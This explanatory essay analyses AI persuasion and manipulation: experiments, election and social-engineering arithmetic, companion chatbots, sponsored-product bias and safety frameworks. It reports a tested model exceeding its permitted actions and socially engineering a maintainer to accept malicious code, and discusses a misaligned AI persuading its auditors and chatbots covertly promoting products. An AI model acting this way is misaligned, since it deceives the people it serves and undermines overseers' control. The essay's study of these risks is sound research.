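El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to weaken people's ability to decide for themselves. The same person can do both at once, as when a fitness coach cites proven health benefits and also shames a client about his body. Rational persuasion can also do harm, for example if good arguments convince someone to give a child a nutritious meal and nobody knows that the child is allergic to it.

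Most experiments on AI persuasion mainly measure rational persuasion. Researchers ask a model to argue for a policy, and it is usually most persuasive when they ask it for facts, although some of the facts it gives are false. Research ethics also rule out the worst methods. Linch points out that people who use AI for illegitimate ends won't follow such rules. The people behind the Reddit accounts that posed as trauma victims didn't either. A ceiling found in ordinary experiments would therefore apply mostly to open argument. Nobody knows whether flattery, intimidation or a faked emergency would have a higher or lower ceiling.

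*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested manipulation more directly. In nine studies, 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India made decisions about public policy, finance or health. Some talked with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. Others talked with a model that also had a hidden goal but had no such instructions and was told not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards.

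Gemini 3 Pro changed people's beliefs and behavior, but using manipulative tactics more often did not consistently make it more successful. A developer therefore can't judge how dangerous a model is just by counting its manipulative tactics. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) adds that the model was least effective on health and that success in one domain did not predict success in another. A ceiling measured on policy questions might therefore not apply to investment advice.

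### What a ceiling would limit

To turn the formula for total influence into a rough measure of harm, we can add one more term:

harm = total influence × harm per person changed

A ceiling would limit how far a message moves the people who attend to it, but not how many people it reaches, what share of them attend or how much of the effect lasts. Even if no AI could ever do better than the untrained members of the public in Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, who moved attitudes by 4.7 points, a persuader could buy dozens of AI conversations for the price of one with a person. Those people earned £12 an hour, so a typical 14-minute conversation cost £2.80 in wages. Chen and colleagues put the computing cost of a chatbot conversation at about five cents.

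A ceiling on the average effect also doesn't cap how far any one person can move. An average of two points could mean that everyone moves by two points, or that one person in 20 moves by 40 and nobody else moves. Among people who initially opposed the position they heard, 48 percent ended up supporting it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with different groups of human persuaders. Some of them might have changed their answers anyway, but an average effect of 14 points doesn't mean that everyone becomes slightly less opposed.

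### Swinging an election

In the earlier example, a campaign texts 100,000 voters, 1,700 reply, and the chatbot immediately wins over 221 of them. If all 221 would otherwise have voted for the opponent, the campaign could overturn a lead of about 440 votes. If it sent the texts a month before the election, only 85 would still support its candidate on election day, enough to overturn a lead of about 170. Small effects can therefore decide very close races. The chatbot would probably win over fewer voters if they already knew the candidates.

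The risk of manipulation by text message depends mostly on the reply rate. A chatbot that convinced everyone who replied would still change only 1.7 percent of the votes, so a ceiling on persuasion adds little protection when most voters already ignore the texts. A ceiling also wouldn't help much if campaigns found a way to get voters' attention. If half the electorate talked with a chatbot just before the vote, an effect of 13 percentage points on those people would change 6.5 percent of all votes.

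If rival campaigns used equally persuasive chatbots, their effects would largely cancel out. A one-sided advantage in reach is therefore more worrying than a high level of persuasion on both sides.

### Moving a few officials or employees

Someone who wants a password, a signature or a change to a piece of software doesn't need to shift average opinion. If each target has a probability *p* of agreeing, and the targets decide independently, the chance that at least one of *n* targets agrees is

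1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p*, the chance of succeeding with any one person, is only 2 percent, an attacker who tries 50 people has a 64 percent chance of succeeding with at least one. With 200 people, the chance is 98 percent. AI makes it cheap to try many people, and an attacker can drop anyone who seems suspicious, so a ceiling would be reassuring only if it were extremely close to zero.

The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes an incident of this kind from the institute's own testing. In the summer of 2026, a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its permitted actions and used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The institute also mentions reports that state-linked groups have used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers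 at Western companies. These cases show that the threat is real, but not how often such attempts succeed.

The harm depends mainly on how much power each target has. An organization can reduce that power by requiring several people to approve important decisions. If three people must agree and each has an independent 2 percent chance of being fooled, the chance of fooling all three is 8 in a million. The real chance would be higher, because a story that fools one person is more likely to fool the others.

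Bartels's model also suggests that the request matters more than the persuader's skill. A minister is probably certain about her main policies, but an employee who gets a routine-looking request to reset an account may have no firm view about it.

### A long relationship with one user

El-Sayed and colleagues cite the case of a Belgian man who died by suicide after talking for six weeks with a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him to end his life. We can't establish from one case what would have happened without the chatbot. But we would also learn almost nothing about this danger from a study of average attitude change after a single conversation.

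Repetition and retention matter most in a long relationship with an AI. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that persuasion can proceed in steps too small to notice. If part of each conversation's effect never fades, the total can keep growing even if every conversation has a low ceiling. The relationship may also harm someone without changing any opinion that researchers measure. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes long-term studies in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Attachment was strongest to AI that was moderately relationship-seeking, so this response curve may have a peak. A peak would offer little protection, because a developer who tests several versions for how often users return could find it by accident.

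Averages are especially misleading about rare outcomes. If people's inclination to do something dangerous follows a bell curve, and only those more than three standard deviations above the average do it, that is about 1,350 people in a million. If a chatbot raises everyone's inclination by 0.2 standard deviations, the number rises to about 2,550. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, that shift is five points, an unremarkable result for a conversation with AI.

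On average, an experiment with 1,000 people in each group would have one or two such cases in the control group and two or three in the chatbot group, far too few to tell the groups apart. The example assumes that the chatbot shifts everyone equally. If it influenced vulnerable people more, the rare outcome could become much more common while the average hardly changed. Researchers would have to look for this harm in records from very large numbers of users, because it would be too hard to detect in small experiments and deliberately exposing vulnerable people to it would be unethical.

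### A provider that tilts its answers

A company that runs a popular chatbot already has its users' attention. Hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots each week, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. The number of people reached therefore matters most. The company can also keep influencing users for as long as they use the product, so the fading of persuasive effects offers less protection than it does against a single conversation.

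The best direct evidence on politics is the eight-week covert experiment, which estimated an effect of one percentage point, though the true effect may have been zero. A one-point effect is possible even under a very low ceiling, and it would mean that a chatbot with 50 million voters among its users could change the views of 500,000 of them on one issue.

A provider might also tilt answers without meaning to. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that five leading models had consistent preferences between entities. When simulated users asked for donation advice, all five models gave advice that matched their preferences without being told to. Because the users were simulated, we don't know how many real donors would have followed the advice.

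Deliberate bias can have a much larger effect when people start with no strong preference. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose one to receive from a catalog of 5,495. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others asked a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models.

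| How participants chose | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

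The detection score is the share of a participant's suspected books that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scores zero. Compared with the search page, instructing the chatbot to promote sponsored books nearly tripled the share of people who chose one. The chat format alone made little difference. All five models had similar effects, so a company wouldn't need the best model to influence people's choices this way.

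The chatbots rarely invented anything outright. The tactics most strongly associated with success were describing the other books flatly and adding caveats about them. The chatbots chose these tactics themselves, so the association may not be causal, but if it is, checking each sentence for accuracy would miss most of the manipulation.

Participants apparently didn't care much which book they got. When they could take $1 instead, only 30 to 39 percent kept the book, even though the average book in the catalog cost $7.40. In a pilot study, almost everyone preferred $2. In Bartels's terms, these people had very little certainty for the chatbot to overcome, so the result is not a reason to expect a chatbot to triple a candidate's vote.

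In the keep-or-cash choice, people who had talked with a promoting chatbot kept their books about as often as everyone else, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign of genuine conviction. But we would see the same result if most participants were nearly indifferent between several decent books. The catalog came from lists of readers' favorites, and the chatbot searched it for books that fitted each request, so the sponsored choice was usually a reasonable one. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in each group with a promoting chatbot, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book.

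The warning and labels had no clear effect on choices, whereas the card that revealed a political chatbot's instructions halved the chatbot's effect. People with weak preferences may have little reason to resist promotion even when they know about it. However, Salvi and colleagues tested the labels in a separate experiment a few weeks later, and the estimated drop of 5.7 percentage points is uncertain enough that the labels could have helped somewhat.

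Hiding the promotion cut the chatbot's advantage over the search page from 38.8 percentage points to 18.3, so a provider that wants to avoid suspicion has to give up much of its influence. If a chatbot has the same bias with everyone, outside testers can ask it the same question thousands of times and find a bias that no single user would notice. Competition also helps if users can easily switch and rival chatbots don't have the same bias. These protections would limit manipulation more than a ceiling on persuasion would.

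### Persuading the people who supervise AI

Hackenburg and colleagues also name a risk that an AI with the wrong goals could influence the people who audit it. Auditors have to read what the AI writes, so they can't avoid its influence by ignoring it. There may be very few of them, but persuading even one could do great harm if that person's decision determines what the AI can do next. The effect on each person therefore matters more here than in any of the other cases.

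A low enough ceiling would be somewhat reassuring, but the existing experiments don't show whether there is one. Their participants were members of the public discussing politics or charity, whereas someone supervising an AI judges technical work, often over a long period. Her training might make her harder to fool, or she might be easier to fool because she depends on the AI for most of what she knows about the work. If she is already close to approving something, even a small effect could lead her to approve it.

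Supervisors can rely on more than their own resistance to argument. They can run tests that don't depend on the AI's explanations and have people who haven't talked to the AI review the decision. Both measures would be useful whether or not persuasion has a ceiling.

### How institutions treat the risk

Institutions disagree about whether AI manipulation is among the most severe risks. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to track dangerous capabilities. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for tracking a risk: it should be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

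Persuasive effects fade, which gives some support to the view that persuasion can be undone. But people act on their new opinions in the meantime, and voters who later change their minds again can't take back their votes.

Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi agrees that much of the problem needs a response from society but argues that this doesn't excuse OpenAI. Under the earlier version of the framework, a model reached the "Critical" level if its content could persuade almost anyone to act. A ceiling near the effects measured so far would permanently keep models below that level. But the ceiling would not stop a provider from tilting its answers or a fraudster from finding one gullible employee, so the old threshold was too high to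 catch most of the threats discussed here.

OpenAI has since restored harmful manipulation to its public commitments in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which it published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements. The framework also covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and it serves as the company's public summary of its safety measures under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

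That code is voluntary, while the EU's AI Act is binding. Akbulut and colleagues write that both define harmful manipulation mainly by its results. The Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. But before a release, a developer can observe a model's behavior much more easily than it can predict the effects on users. A definition based on significant harm could also miss a slant that does each person very little harm but affects millions. Akbulut and colleagues therefore want developers to measure manipulative behavior as well as its outcomes.

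Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. The threshold is still "exploratory" in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. The definition includes change over repeated interactions, so a model could still reach the threshold even if there were a ceiling on the effect of a single conversation. But Google gives no figure for "substantially", so evaluators could reasonably disagree about whether a model that moves attitudes by 14 points qualifies.

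Google argues against very costly security for such models because manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. It still recommends the same security level as for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. It classifies manipulation as misuse by people, and deals separately with models that might evade human oversight.

The UK AI Security Institute supplies evidence but does not set a threshold. Its December 2026 review draws on dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants. The institute's researchers ran or helped run many of the largest experiments on AI persuasion, so companies and regulators who set thresholds will depend heavily on what it chooses to measure.

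### Alarm and calm

In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) considers persuasion one of the most important AI capabilities to worry about. By "superhuman" he means substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, not capable of hypnosis. His definition of persuasion also includes changing what people think others will do. If each general believes that all the others support a coup, the coup may succeed even though nobody has changed his mind about whether it is a good idea. Experiments on policy arguments can't reveal a ceiling for that kind of influence.

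He fears that such an AI could help bring about a takeover, or lock people into beliefs and preferences they would have rejected after more thought. But he now thinks it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive before AI can fully automate AI research.

Simon and Tadepalli argue against alarm because, outside experiments, attention is scarce and established views are hard to change. Most persuasive effects also fade within months, which strengthens their argument. It is strong for elections, where campaigns compete for the attention of voters who have mostly made up their minds, but much weaker for a chatbot that people choose to consult about things they haven't decided.

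Whether competition protects people depends on who has access to the technology. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a campaign or lobbying firm with the most capable AI could defeat rivals who have a stronger case. This risk depends heavily on whether persuasion has a ceiling. On the saturating curve used earlier, someone with twice as much of the relevant input as a rival leads by 2.7 points when the rival has 40 units, but by only 0.9 points when the rival has 200. On the logarithmic curve, having twice as much gives a lead of 3.3 points regardless of how much the rival has.

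A ceiling would therefore help weaker competitors catch up. Small models became more persuasive by choosing among draft replies, which suggests that persuasive skill will be hard to monopolize even without a ceiling. Access to an audience is easier to monopolize, because a rival campaign that buys an equally persuasive chatbot still can't make another company's users talk to it.
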